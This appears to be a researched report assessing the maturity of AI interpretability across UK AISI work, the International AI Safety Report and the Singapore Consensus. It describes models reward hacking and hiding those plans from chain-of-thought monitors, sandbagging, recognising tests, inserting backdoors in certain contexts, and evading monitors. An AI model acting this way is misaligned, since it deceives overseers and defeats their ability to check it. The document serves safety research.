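*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, January 2025) set out the alignment team's most developed task for interpretability. Geoffrey Irving is the institute's chief scientist. A context is everything a model is given when it responds, including its instructions and the conversation so far. The paper describes a model that behaves well in context A but would behave maliciously in a related context B, and that in some sense "knows" this. The task is to find B, given A.

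Suppose a developer asks a model to write a login page and gets secure code, but the model would have added a backdoor if the request had also mentioned that nobody would review the code. The developer has never written that version of the request, so has never seen the bad behaviour. Irving and his colleagues find this problem "frustratingly concrete" because the developer is only missing a piece of text that produces a bad result when run through the model.

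In the safety case for debate, the developer has to defend four claims: training has taught the systems to play the game well, the game rewards correct answers when they do, the systems behave similarly after release, and answers that are correct most of the time are safe enough. Exploration hacking threatens the first claim, and a method for eliciting bad contexts could help to defend it.

1. One debater wins with a wrong answer. A counterargument exists that would defeat it, and the opposing model is capable of making that counterargument.

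2. The models systematically avoid counterarguments of this type, so training never rewards one. The scores settle, and the developer concludes that the models have learned to play well.

3. The developer searches the models' internals for a continuation of the debate that would be bad for the current winner. If the search works, it produces the missing counterargument.

4. The developer adds the counterargument to the debate and lets it continue. If the winner now loses, this confirms the find, and nobody has to interpret any activations to see it.

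5. The developer uses the result in further training. If the search needs a lot of computing power, the developer can run it occasionally and train cheaper models or classifiers to reproduce what it finds.

The same method could also help with the claim about behaviour after release. AISI's *Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, suggests using the contexts to build training data that closely resembles real use. A model trained on such data would meet fewer unfamiliar situations later. Irving, Bloom and Korbak suggest also using the search in control, where it might uncover a signal that would make an AI monitor ignore an attack.

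The agenda explains the appeal of this problem by contrasting it with "full neural network decompilation". Decompiling software means turning machine code back into source code that people can read. Decompiling a neural network would mean producing a readable account of everything it computes, which is far beyond current methods. To elicit a bad context, researchers need to understand only enough of the network to find one piece of text. Other researchers can meanwhile work on debate as if this part were already solved.

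The problem also avoids one of the main objections in the International AI Safety Report, that researchers have nothing to check an interpretation against. Here they can run the text through the model and look at the output, and this check works even if the theory that led them to the text was partly wrong. *Eliciting bad contexts* says that eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, may be harder because it does not come with a way to confirm the answer.

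However, the check only works when the search finds something. If it finds nothing, either the model has no bad contexts or the search missed them, and anyone making a safety case needs to know which. Researchers can estimate how often a search fails by testing it on "model organisms", which are models in which they have planted bad behaviour. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this research programme, Jacob Pfau proposes creating such models and using them to improve interpretability methods step by step. But planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour a model developed by itself.

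### How far the search had got

Irving and his colleagues thought the search would presumably need a white-box method, and Bloom sketched a possible one. Researchers could already bring out hidden behaviours by changing a model's activations, starting from a single prompt. This shows that the model is capable of a behaviour but does not provide a text that would trigger it. To find one, researchers could search a large collection for texts that produce similar activations, but these might look nothing like context A. They could instead start from A and gradually change its wording to strengthen the activations they want. Others had already done something similar for individual neurons, and Bloom thought the technique could extend to the features found by sparse autoencoders.

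Bloom did not claim that this combination would be enough, and the three researchers wrote that none of the approaches worked yet. The May agenda presents the problem as an example of the institute's work but leaves out the researchers' statement. It therefore shows that the institute had found a suitable goal for interpretability, but not how far away that goal was.

The definition also has difficulties. It may be easier for a model to recognize that a bad context exists than to construct the whole text. Irving and his colleagues did not expect this to be most of the problem in practice. They were less sure how to handle jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. If a sufficiently unusual input can make any model misbehave, then every model has bad contexts, and finding one reveals little about the model's intentions.

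A reader raised this objection in the comments, pointing out that someone with enough control over a model's input can make it produce almost any output. Someone from the institute's side agreed that this was a real problem and that it prevented the institute from using its experience of attacking models, but maintained that there is still a meaningful difference between a model that an attacker forces into bad behaviour and one that would behave badly by itself. Another reader suggested searching only among plausible inputs. Nobody in the discussion offered a full definition, so in early 2025 the problem was less precisely defined than it first appears.

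Solving it would still leave gaps in the safety case for debate. The AISI alignment team also has to deal with "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater quickly builds an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would take impractically long to find the flaw. Interpretability would not obviously help solve this problem, and the team was looking for a solution in the rules of the debate.

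### A list of what does not work yet

In August 2025, the institute published research problems for the Alignment Project, its programme for funding outside researchers, and gave interpretability its own page. A list of open problems naturally concentrates on weaknesses, but this one is still informative because AISI describes what is wrong with current techniques more directly than in the agenda. Besides eliciting bad contexts, the page covers lie detection, interpretability for future models, and changing a model's internals to control or test it.

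The institute asks whether a lie detector that works in one setting, or on a current model, will also work in another setting or on a later model. If there are "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that any advanced model must use to deceive, that would be a strong argument that it will. If there are none, a future model could deceive in a way that today's probes were never trained or tested on.

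It is also uncertain what the probes detect. A model may represent whether a statement is true, how confident it is in the statement, what the user believes, and whether it intends to mislead the user. These often go together in training examples, so a probe could learn one while researchers think it has learned another. For instance, a probe that actually tracks what the user believes would give false alarms whenever the model corrected the user.

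The institute also asks how detectors would deteriorate if developers trained models against them. This can happen by accident if the training process is exposed to information about which answers a monitor has flagged. The institute also asks whether several detectors together would do better than a single probe, one of the questions on which it knew of no earlier work. It suggests combining probes with interrogation, so that evaluators could put a specific statement to a model and watch its activations as it answers. This method would be both black-box and white-box, so the two approaches are less like alternatives than the agenda implies.

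The institute's concerns about future models are cost, known faults in current methods, and changes in how AI works. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train. Because they learn to use as few features as possible, they can also produce features with "holes", meaning that the features fail to respond to some examples of the concept they seem to represent. A safety monitor based on such a feature could miss an important case.

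Labelling features could become harder too. Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the words on which it is active, but if a model reasons in its activations instead of in text, there may be no relevant words. Very capable models may also use concepts that no human has. AISI suggests practising on systems that already exceed human ability in one area, such as chess programs, or that model biological data. It also asks whether AI agents could do some of the work by finding strange behaviour in a model and diagnosing its cause. The International AI Safety Report had found no clear barrier to scaling up such automation, whereas AISI lists it as an open problem.

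Early studies had suggested ways to change a model's internal representations while it runs, but the institute writes that none had yet proved to be "a reliable, central technique". It thought a better one might let evaluators stop a model from recognising a test, draw out abilities that it was hiding, or change what it believes about its situation to see whether it then misbehaves. Another possibility is to reword a test until the model no longer suspects that it is being tested, which would leave the model itself unaltered.

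This programme is more ambitious than the agenda and describes the available tools less favourably. The two are compatible if the institute saw interpretability as a long-term investment. It was prepared to pay outsiders to work on hard questions about the field, while asking its own staff to test the simplest techniques on immediate problems.

### From white-box control to model transparency

By July 2025, the institute had its own staff working on white-box methods. That month, *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which had nine authors, gave an update on their sandbagging work. Joseph Bloom, one of the three people who had described the problem of eliciting bad contexts, had previously done independent research in mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research.

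By December 2025 the institute was publishing work from a team called Model Transparency, which Bloom leads. The team also included Jordan Taylor and Sid Black, who had both signed the July update. The new name describes a goal that any method might serve, while "White Box Control" described a type of method. The change fits the institute's insistence on comparing methods, but it does not prove that anyone there had lost confidence in white-box ones.

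The institute has itself tested white-box detection. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has methods for detecting sandbagging, but these methods may become less effective as models improve.

AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline of 7 June 2026, describes what the Model Transparency team planned to do next. The team, which Irving advises, aims to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent, using both white-box and black-box methods. Possible projects include using probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles to detect misalignment that behavioural tests would miss. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

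Other projects in the advertisement involve no interpretability. New staff might use the institute's special access to reasoning text from several developers to compare how easy it is to monitor the chains of thought of different companies' models. Experience with interpretability or white-box methods counts in an applicant's favour but is not essential. The team also reviews developers' safety cases before the developers decide whether to release a model, so its members could show white-box evidence to the people making those decisions. The advertisement gives no example of this happening.

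### An explicit verdict in May 2026

The institute judged the maturity of white-box methods directly in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit organisations, and added their own analysis. In a summary of the study, Taylor described white-box methods as "a promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other kinds of oversight.

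This verdict distinguishes between techniques, unlike the summaries of the International AI Safety Report. Companies were starting to use simple techniques, such as linear probes, for some purposes in their products. Researchers were using more advanced techniques experimentally to audit models, but these were not ready for broad use where safety depended on them. The 2025 agenda implied the same distinction, as the institute tested probes and left harder tasks to future research.

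The word "backstop" reflects the researchers' view that other methods could become less useful. They found that chains of thought were the most informative source for monitoring, but that changes in how developers build and train models could make them less informative. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. These are expert judgements about the future, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text.

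White-box methods may deteriorate as well. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post introducing the study, lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties of today's models that may not last. Taylor recommends that researchers measure whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning and whether this makes it harder to train white-box tools afterwards. Taylor also wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together, because a fallback that fails for the same reasons as the main method would offer little protection.

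The study advises developers to use several kinds of oversight at once, including probes, and to keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training so that models do not learn to defeat them. It also recommends more research on both practical and more ambitious white-box methods. Bloom was one of its five authors, so some of this advice favours the authors' own field. They therefore had little reason to understate what the advanced techniques can do, which makes their statement that these techniques are not ready somewhat more convincing.

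By the end of 2026 the need for a fallback had grown. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than expected. On the same day, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. A day later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to understand models fully and towards uses that could improve safety within 18 months.

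## What did the Singapore Consensus ask of interpretability, and what changed in 2026?

In May 2025, the first Singapore Consensus called for interpretability techniques that work at scale and beat black-box methods. The second edition, in July 2026, pointed to AI companies that used interpretability, but it replaced the earlier goal with the more basic question of whether new techniques offer any practical advantage over existing ones. Its corresponding section also kept only mechanistic interpretability from the five strands of research that the first edition had grouped under interpretability.

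### How a list of priorities implies a verdict

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus grades the maturity of interpretability. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the first edition as a practical, shared research agenda. An agenda lists work still to be done, so it indirectly shows what a field cannot yet do. If experts call for techniques that beat an alternative that needs few resources, they presumably think existing techniques don't do so reliably.

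The kind of research an assessment calls for also suggests how mature a field is. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls for more efficient and scalable methods of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, which implies that the existing methods work but are too inefficient to use at large scale. It also calls for concrete definitions and measures for studying goals in AI systems, which implies that researchers could not yet say exactly what they were looking for.

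Experts also set research goals for techniques that already work well, so the goals alone can mislead readers about a technique's maturity. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists goals for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but also describes it as effective at finding vulnerabilities. Judging maturity therefore also requires looking at what the contributors thought a technique could already do.

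The wording was also negotiated. For the first edition, the planning committee's draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and at least 13 other frameworks, including those of the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. For the second, the writers sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds of comment. Neither edition describes a vote. A sentence that more than 100 people can accept will often be cautious, so "unclear" may mean that everyone was uncertain, or that enthusiasts and sceptics chose a word both could accept. The 2026 conclusion says that contributors disagree about how to rank the research goals, but not which goals are disputed.

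### 2025: five strands of verification

The Singapore Consensus treats interpretability as part of verification, which means giving reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification (the description of how it should behave). The same part of the document covers robustness testing, formal proof and model organisms, which are models with planted faults and also appear in the UK institute's plans. Verification is a demanding role for interpretability because people rely on the result as evidence. By contrast, an engineer looking for a bug can benefit from a technique that is often wrong, because a false lead wastes only some time.

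Tegmark and colleagues judged explainability the most harshly of the five strands. They thought it could help diagnose errors and establish who is accountable for a failure, but called current tools "often unreliable". They cited only Sebastian Bordt's 2023 doctoral thesis for this criticism, while the International AI Safety Report gave much more support for similar ones.

They warned that a model's chain of thought may not match its real reasons and that training can make the problem worse. In one case they described, a model wrote "let's hack" before exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them but learned to hide them. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss this behaviour.

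Tracing behaviour to training data could show developers which examples taught a model to resist control, so they could leave out similar material in future. The study of goals had the least to build on, because nobody can inspect a model's goals directly and models only sometimes act on coherent principles.

Both editions give a blunter judgement in a box on terminology, outside the section on interpretability. People often define alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators intend, but the box notes that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values current systems have, if any. In practice, alignment research therefore deals only with behaviour. If interpretability could reliably identify a model's goals, researchers would not need this narrower definition.

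### The case for looking inside

Tegmark and colleagues wrote that the techniques of mechanistic interpretability "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". This is nearly true by definition, since only a method that uses a model's internals can examine them directly. The assessments may still be inaccurate, and developers may be able to learn the same things with less effort by other means. For example, if a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor flagged exactly the same deceptive answers, a developer who already had the monitor would gain little from the probe, even though the probe uses information unavailable to the monitor.

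The first edition describes several possible uses of interpretability. Researchers might find and alter the representations of harmful concepts, such as deception or malice. If the techniques became thorough enough, they could support a safety case. The techniques could also help check other imperfect methods, including unlearning, which may only suppress a model's knowledge, and chain-of-thought analysis.

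The Singapore Consensus said that the techniques "could" or "might" do all of these things. It described the research frontier as developing scalable techniques that "beat black-box baselines" for finding and fixing flaws. By the five tests used here, this implied that mechanistic interpretability had not yet shown that it could scale or outperform baselines.

Interpretability methods are also too unreliable to settle whether unlearning has worked. A more direct check is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the removed knowledge comes back, which requires access to the weights but no interpretation of them. The 2026 edition recommends such tests for openly released models and reports that even unlearning methods designed to withstand retraining hold out for only several hundred steps.

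The first edition makes its most confident claim about interpretability in its passage on honesty. A model's false statement may be a mistake or a lie, depending on what the model internally treats as true. Tegmark and colleagues wrote that mechanistic techniques "can determine" this in some cases. In others, researchers lack this insight and so cannot measure whether the model is honest.

In 2026, the Singapore Consensus changed "can determine" to "can suggest". It cites a 2023 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, so a new study does not seem to have prompted the change. The more cautious wording is easier to defend because, as the UK institute pointed out, a probe for truth may have learned something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the user believes.

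### 2026: from a target to a question

The second edition renames the section "Understanding system behavior and cognition" and breaks up the old grouping.

| Strand | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Develop scalable techniques that beat black-box baselines | Find out whether and how new techniques offer practical advantages |
| Explainability | Tools "often unreliable" and in need of improvement | No entry of its own in the main report |
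| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Not always faithful, and training may make it misleading | Same judgement, moved to the chapter on control |
| Attribution to training data | Make methods more efficient and scalable | Same aims, moved to the section on training data |
| Study of goals | Define and measure goals, and learn how models represent them | No entry of its own |
| Cognitive science of models | No entry | Unclear whether it will mature enough for verification |

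The two strands that moved kept most of their wording, so the contributors had not obviously changed their minds about either. Chain-of-thought research became more prominent: the control chapter now opens with a list of priorities that includes keeping chains of thought faithful and possible to monitor. Attribution to training data now appears beside data filtering, which has clearer practical results. The 2026 edition cites a study by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text related to biological hazards from a model's training data. The filtering made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after training did.

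The second edition's companion report on AI agents returns to explainability as part of "legibility", the capacity to represent an agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning steps in terms that people can understand. The companion report describes legibility as one of the best-established requirements in AI governance, but notes a growing consensus that conventional explainability and interpretability methods have limited value for agents. For example, if an agent deletes a file after 30 steps, scoring the influence of each word in its instructions does little to explain why.

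*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports some progress in mechanistic interpretability. Developers of some frontier models had begun using it to supplement their alignment evaluations and to monitor models while they run. The 2026 edition cites an Anthropic system card and a paper by Kramár and colleagues for these uses, neither of which the 2025 edition mentions. This is only a modest advance on the last of the five tests, use in real decisions, because the 2026 edition describes no case in which the evidence changed a decision.

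They also found it "unclear if and how much unique, practical value" the techniques offer, though the same summary lists "unique ways" to identify deception and other harmful behaviour as an advantage. Both can be true, because a method can provide a kind of evidence that no other method does without improving anyone's decisions. Still, the change since 2025 is substantial. The 2025 target of beating the baselines assumed that researchers could reach it, while the 2026 assessment left open whether new techniques have practical advantages.

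The comparison also became harder in 2026, because new techniques now have to compete with "simple mechanistic" methods as well as the black-box baselines of 2025. The contributors give no examples, but a linear probe is the obvious candidate.

In this passage, the contributors questioned only the value of new techniques. They treated simple techniques as part of the standard that new ones should beat, and did not imply that probes are useless. The control chapters of both editions also list monitoring a system's "internal cognition" as one of several ways to watch a running system. The 2026 chapter describes monitoring in general as simple to implement and nearly universal among frontier systems, but does not say how much of it uses activations.

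The second edition drops the statement that mechanistic interpretability could support safety cases. The introduction to the verification section still says that the section's methods, which include interpretability, can play a central role in safety cases. The contributors may therefore have cut the statement because it was repetitive, not because they had lost confidence in interpretability.

The loss of the section on model organisms matters more. Researchers plant a fault in these models, so they know the right answer when they interpret them, which they usually don't with an ordinary model. The first edition compares the models to laboratory mice with induced diseases. Tegmark and colleagues called this research important and cited a survey that found it underrepresented. It is one of the best ways to assess the practical value of interpretability, which the 2026 contributors made their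 main question.

The contributors seem to have placed mechanistic interpretability roughly between two other methods of verification, red-teaming and quantitative guarantees, since some developers already use it but its added value is uncertain. The contributors described red-teaming as effective in practice and cited a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. They thought quantitative guarantees could be valuable if research succeeded, but that current methods were not practical for frontier systems.

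### Studying behaviour instead

The new strand, the cognitive science of AI models, tries to understand models through experiments on their behaviour, much as psychologists study people. One approach starts from the task a model was trained to do. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues reasoned that language models, which learn to predict likely text, should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, and found that they do. The researchers did not need to look at activations to make or test this prediction.

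Other researchers study whether a model's persona, the character it presents, forms a coherent pattern. This matters for safety because no developer can test every situation. A model that is honest in tests because it has a stable honest persona will probably be honest in unfamiliar situations too, but a model that has learned a separate habit for each type of test may not be.

The 2026 edition does not treat this as a mature replacement for interpretability. It judges the method unlikely to be enough for very strong assurances, and says it is uncertain whether it will ever meet the needs of verification. It does not explain why, but its chapter on risk assessment suggests one reason. Some models can recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model often stated that it might be in a test, so Apollo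 concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. An experiment on a model's persona could fail in the same way.

The contributors suggested dealing with models that recognise tests by removing clues that reveal a test, designing evaluations that are harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour, and developing controls that future systems could not easily evade. Like the summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the chapter does not propose white-box methods as a remedy.

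The boundary between the two approaches is also less clear than the section suggests. The contributors defined the cognitive science of models as an alternative to studying internal concepts, but one work they cited for it, by Sofroniew and colleagues, appeared on Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research.

### What the note for policymakers leaves out

The second edition's note on research priorities by policy area covers seven areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control, and lists the research experts consider most urgent in each. Neither the note nor the executive summary mentions interpretability.

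This omission is weak evidence about the field's value. The section numbers the note gives for its priorities cover 16 of the 21 research sections in the main report. The five missing sections are those on system behaviour and cognition, truthfulness, quantitative verification, interaction between agents, and infrastructure and institutions for agents. Few people would conclude from this that the contributors considered truthfulness unimportant.

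The omission also does not show that interpretability had lost favour since 2025, because the first edition has no such note. Short accounts of that edition had already left the topic out. The Decoder's news summary, *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, covers risk assessment, safety guarantees and oversight but not interpretability, and the article by the Singapore officials does the same.

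Inclusion in the note also depends partly on urgency, so it does not show how mature a field is. The note lists research priorities for the science of child safety even though it calls that science "comparatively mature" and says that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. An undeveloped field can be missing because the problem it addresses seems less immediate.

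The omission may be partly because much of the note concerns harms that had already grown, such as cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and damage to users' mental health. The contributors thought that established methods, including fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring, could probably have prevented some recent incidents. For those incidents, the pressing question was why companies had not used these methods, and a better understanding of a model's internals would not answer it.

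This explanation does not work for loss of control, where a model might hide its intentions and interpretability is most obviously useful. There, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tests that remain valid when a model recognises them, secure access for independent testers, checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and chains of thought that stay readable and accurately reflect the model's reasoning. White-box methods could help with several of these, but the note does not say so. An official using it to decide what to fund would find a reason to support research on a model's written reasoning, but no explicit reason to support research on its activations.

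## Do the assessments agree, and are they independent?

The three bodies of work agree that interpretability is promising, that it gives only a partial understanding of models, and that its more advanced techniques have yet to prove better than simpler ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because several people held senior roles in both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and the UK AI Security Institute helped to run the Report.

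### The verdicts under the five tests

The table shows each body of work's most recent judgement on each test of maturity, taken from an older document where the latest ones don't address that test.

| Test | The Report | UK institute | The Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Techniques are unreliable and can mislead (2026) | Uncertain what probes detect; some features miss examples of their concept (2025) | Explainability tools "often unreliable" (2025); no verdict on mechanistic interpretability |
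| Scale | Researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output (2026) | "Unclear" whether mechanistic interpretability will scale far enough (2025) | Scalable techniques are still a research goal (2025) |
| Advantage over baselines | "Rarely competitive" in practice (2026) | Needs testing case by case (2025); chains of thought are the most informative source for monitoring (2026) | "Unclear" for new techniques (2026) |
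| Robustness | Monitors of internal computation lack it (2026) | Unknown whether lie detectors will work in new settings or on later models (2025) | No verdict specific to interpretability |
| Use in real decisions | Little use in production systems (2026) | Companies are starting to use simple probes; advanced techniques are experimental (2026) | Some developers use it in alignment evaluations and to monitor running models (2026) |

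All three assessments are sceptical about how interpretability compares with simpler techniques, but the Report is the harshest. Its January 2025 edition left out this comparison, and the February 2026 edition restored it in two forms. A table of safeguards says that interpretability and safety verification tools are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice", which means that they usually perform worse. The main text says that such methods are not "known to be competitive" with other ways of evaluating a model, which means only that nobody has shown that they are.

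The milder statement is close to the second edition of the Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which found it unclear whether new techniques can compete. The harsher statement cites a single study, *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models. This study is narrow support for a judgement that also covers mathematical proofs of safety.

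The three assessments seem to disagree most about how much interpretability is used in practice. The Report said in February 2026 that it had seen little use in production. By July, the Consensus could cite developers who used it to monitor running models. Practice may have changed in those five months, but the documents also classify the techniques differently. The Report's table of safeguards lists monitors of a model's internal computation separately from interpretability, and describes them as a potentially efficient way to detect deception. A probe in a company's product therefore counts as a monitor in the Report and as interpretability in the Consensus.

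The Consensus says the least about faithfulness and robustness, although it treats interpretability as a form of verification, for which both matter a great deal. Its 2026 chapter on control warns that monitors in general are vulnerable to attack and can become less reliable if developers train models on the monitors' outputs. Both warnings presumably apply to probes too, but the Consensus does not say so.

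The assessments also emphasised different things. The Report concentrated on what the techniques cannot yet do, and the 2026 Consensus on whether new techniques add anything to existing ones. The UK institute was more concerned with what happens if chains of thought stop being informative. Its researchers could therefore recommend investing in white-box methods that currently perform worse than the alternatives, without contradicting the other two assessments.

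### The same people and sources

At least six people worked on both editions of the Consensus and both full editions of the Report. The table shows the roles of three of them: the Report's chair and two lead writers of the latest Consensus.

| | Report, January 2025 | Consensus, May 2025 | Report, February 2026 | Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee | Chair | Steering committee |
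| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Writing group | Lead writer |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator | Adviser to the chair, then consultant | Lead writer |

Of the three, only Casper had a writing role in all four editions, which makes him the closest link between the texts. Mindermann had a smaller part in the 2026 Report, advising Bengio during the planning phase from February to July 2025 and then consulting for the team. Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the Report, but he was only one member of each Consensus committee. None of the editions names the writers of its passages on interpretability, so the contributor lists do not show whether any of the three wrote the verdicts.

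Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers to both full editions of the Report and sat on both Consensus committees. Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group for both editions of the Report, contributed to the first Consensus and helped coordinate the writing of the second. Others worked on fewer of the four editions. Dawn Song, for example, was a senior adviser to the January 2025 Report and sat on both Consensus committees. In all, half of the first Consensus committee had a formal role in the January 2025 Report. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 Report, contributed to the July 2026 Consensus.

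The UK institute's verdict is the most independent of the three, because its links to the Report are mostly administrative. The institute coordinated the interim report that Bengio chaired, then shared the secretariat for both full editions with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The secretariat thanked the institute's Geoffrey Irving for support, comments and feedback on the January 2025 edition. One of the institute's secretariat staff, Freya Hempleman, also contributed to the first Consensus. But Irving, Joseph Bloom and Jordan Taylor, who wrote much of the institute's work on interpretability, had no writing role in any edition of the Report or the Consensus.

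The documents also cite one another. The first Consensus builds on the Report and lists the UK institute among its other sources. The 2026 Report then cites both the first Consensus and the institute's research agenda, and the second Consensus draws on the Report again. A reader could therefore count one opinion several times. This is less of a problem for interpretability, because the Report's main passages on it cite research papers rather than the other two assessments.

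### How much the agreement adds

Agreement between assessments is stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose each group of experts would call an immature field immature 80% of the time, and would wrongly call a mature field immature 40% of the time. One such verdict doubles the odds that the field is immature (0.8 / 0.4 = 2), and three independent verdicts multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone who started with even odds would be 67% confident that the field is immature after one verdict and 89% confident after three. If the second and third groups had only repeated the first, this person should still be 67% confident.

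These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much the real verdicts depend on one another. Together, the Report and the Consensus probably provide more evidence than one independent assessment would, but less than two would. Over a hundred people took part in each, and most took part in only one, but the writers who worked on both could have brought the same reading of the literature to each.

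Recruiting entirely different writers would not have made the assessments fully independent, because much of the relevant research comes from a small group of people. In the 2026 Report, for example, Bengio and colleagues claimed that monitors that read internal computation can detect deception, citing a 2025 paper on linear probes led by Goldowsky-Dill, among others. For their claim that these monitors lack robustness, they cited a 2024 paper that Bailey wrote with Casper, Taylor and others. Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill later wrote about monitoring for the UK institute. The institute and the Report's shared view that probes are promising but fragile therefore comes partly from the same researchers.

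This does not make the judgement wrong. People who have built probes or shown how they fail are well placed to judge them, and any competent reviewer would have to consider their experiments. But the strength of the case depends on those experiments, and repeating the conclusion in more official documents adds little to it.

### Whether review provides a check

The best argument for giving the Report more weight is that its reviewers included many people who had no part in the Consensus. For the 2026 edition, specialists outside the writing team reviewed early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All three have done prominent work on interpretability, so their staff had the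 knowledge and a motive to challenge a verdict that was too harsh.

The government-nominated panel is a weaker check on what the report says about interpretability. Its members gave technical feedback, but the writers decided what to do with it. The panel for the January 2025 edition included Canada's chief science adviser and officials from ministries in Kenya and Türkiye, who were chosen to represent their countries, not for their expertise in interpretability. The panel also overlapped with the Consensus. Singapore's nominee, Denise Wong, contributed to both editions of the Consensus, and China's nominee, Yi Zeng, contributed to the first.

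Outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers changed, because none of the four editions includes the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies. None of them records a named dissent on interpretability either. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* said that its contributors continued to disagree on several questions about AI, including how to reduce its risks. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported "significant debate among experts" over the promise of interpretability and mathematical verification, but did not say who held which view or how many people were on each side.

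The conclusion to the 2026 Report describes a high degree of convergence on the core findings, such as that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, but it does not list the promise of interpretability among them. The experts accepted a description of what interpretability techniques can do now, but still disagreed about how far they could develop.

The 2026 edition also revised the verdict of the previous full edition rather than simply copying it. The January 2025 edition said that interpretability techniques can mislead, can fail sanity checks and can prove unhelpful in later uses. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition says that the techniques can mislead "if used incorrectly", and omits the other two criticisms. The 2026 edition is therefore milder about faithfulness, but it is harsher about baselines. The publication of *AxBench* between the two editions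 may explain the harsher judgement. Nothing in the 2026 edition explains the milder one, which could have come from new evidence, a reviewer's objection or a need to save space.

### Whether drafting by consensus makes the wording cautious

If enthusiasts and sceptics choose a word such as "unclear" because both can accept it, the word may reflect their compromise more than what either side believes.

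The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has faced this criticism for longer. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill, Webster et al., 2007) argued that the drive for agreement had led the IPCC to play down important uncertainties. The main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model well. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but readers were likely to remember the range without the caveat.

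Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, reviewed cases in which scientists had underestimated the effects of climate change and called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it partly to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. These norms would affect a single author too, so the pattern cannot show how much of the caution comes from drafting in groups.

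There is also evidence against a general bias towards caution. The IPCC's 2007 assessment contained the false and alarming claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which had passed expert and government review. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and colleagues, found that most of the projections it examined, including some used by the IPCC, predicted global warming fairly accurately. Group drafting therefore does not always make forecasts too mild. It is probably most harmful where the evidence is thin and cautious wording can hide a wide range of views.

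Interpretability is a subject of this kind, but the direction of any bias is harder to predict than for climate change. A less dramatic climate forecast is one that predicts less damage. Calling interpretability immature is a modest claim about the technique but an alarming one about AI safety, because it means that developers lack a way to check their models. Pressure to avoid drama could therefore have softened either the criticism of the field or the praise.

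The procedures also differ, in that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while the Report's writers had full discretion over its content and aimed to describe disagreements as well as agreement. The Consensus is more exposed to the problem, since its organisers designed both editions to bring together "points of broad consensus".

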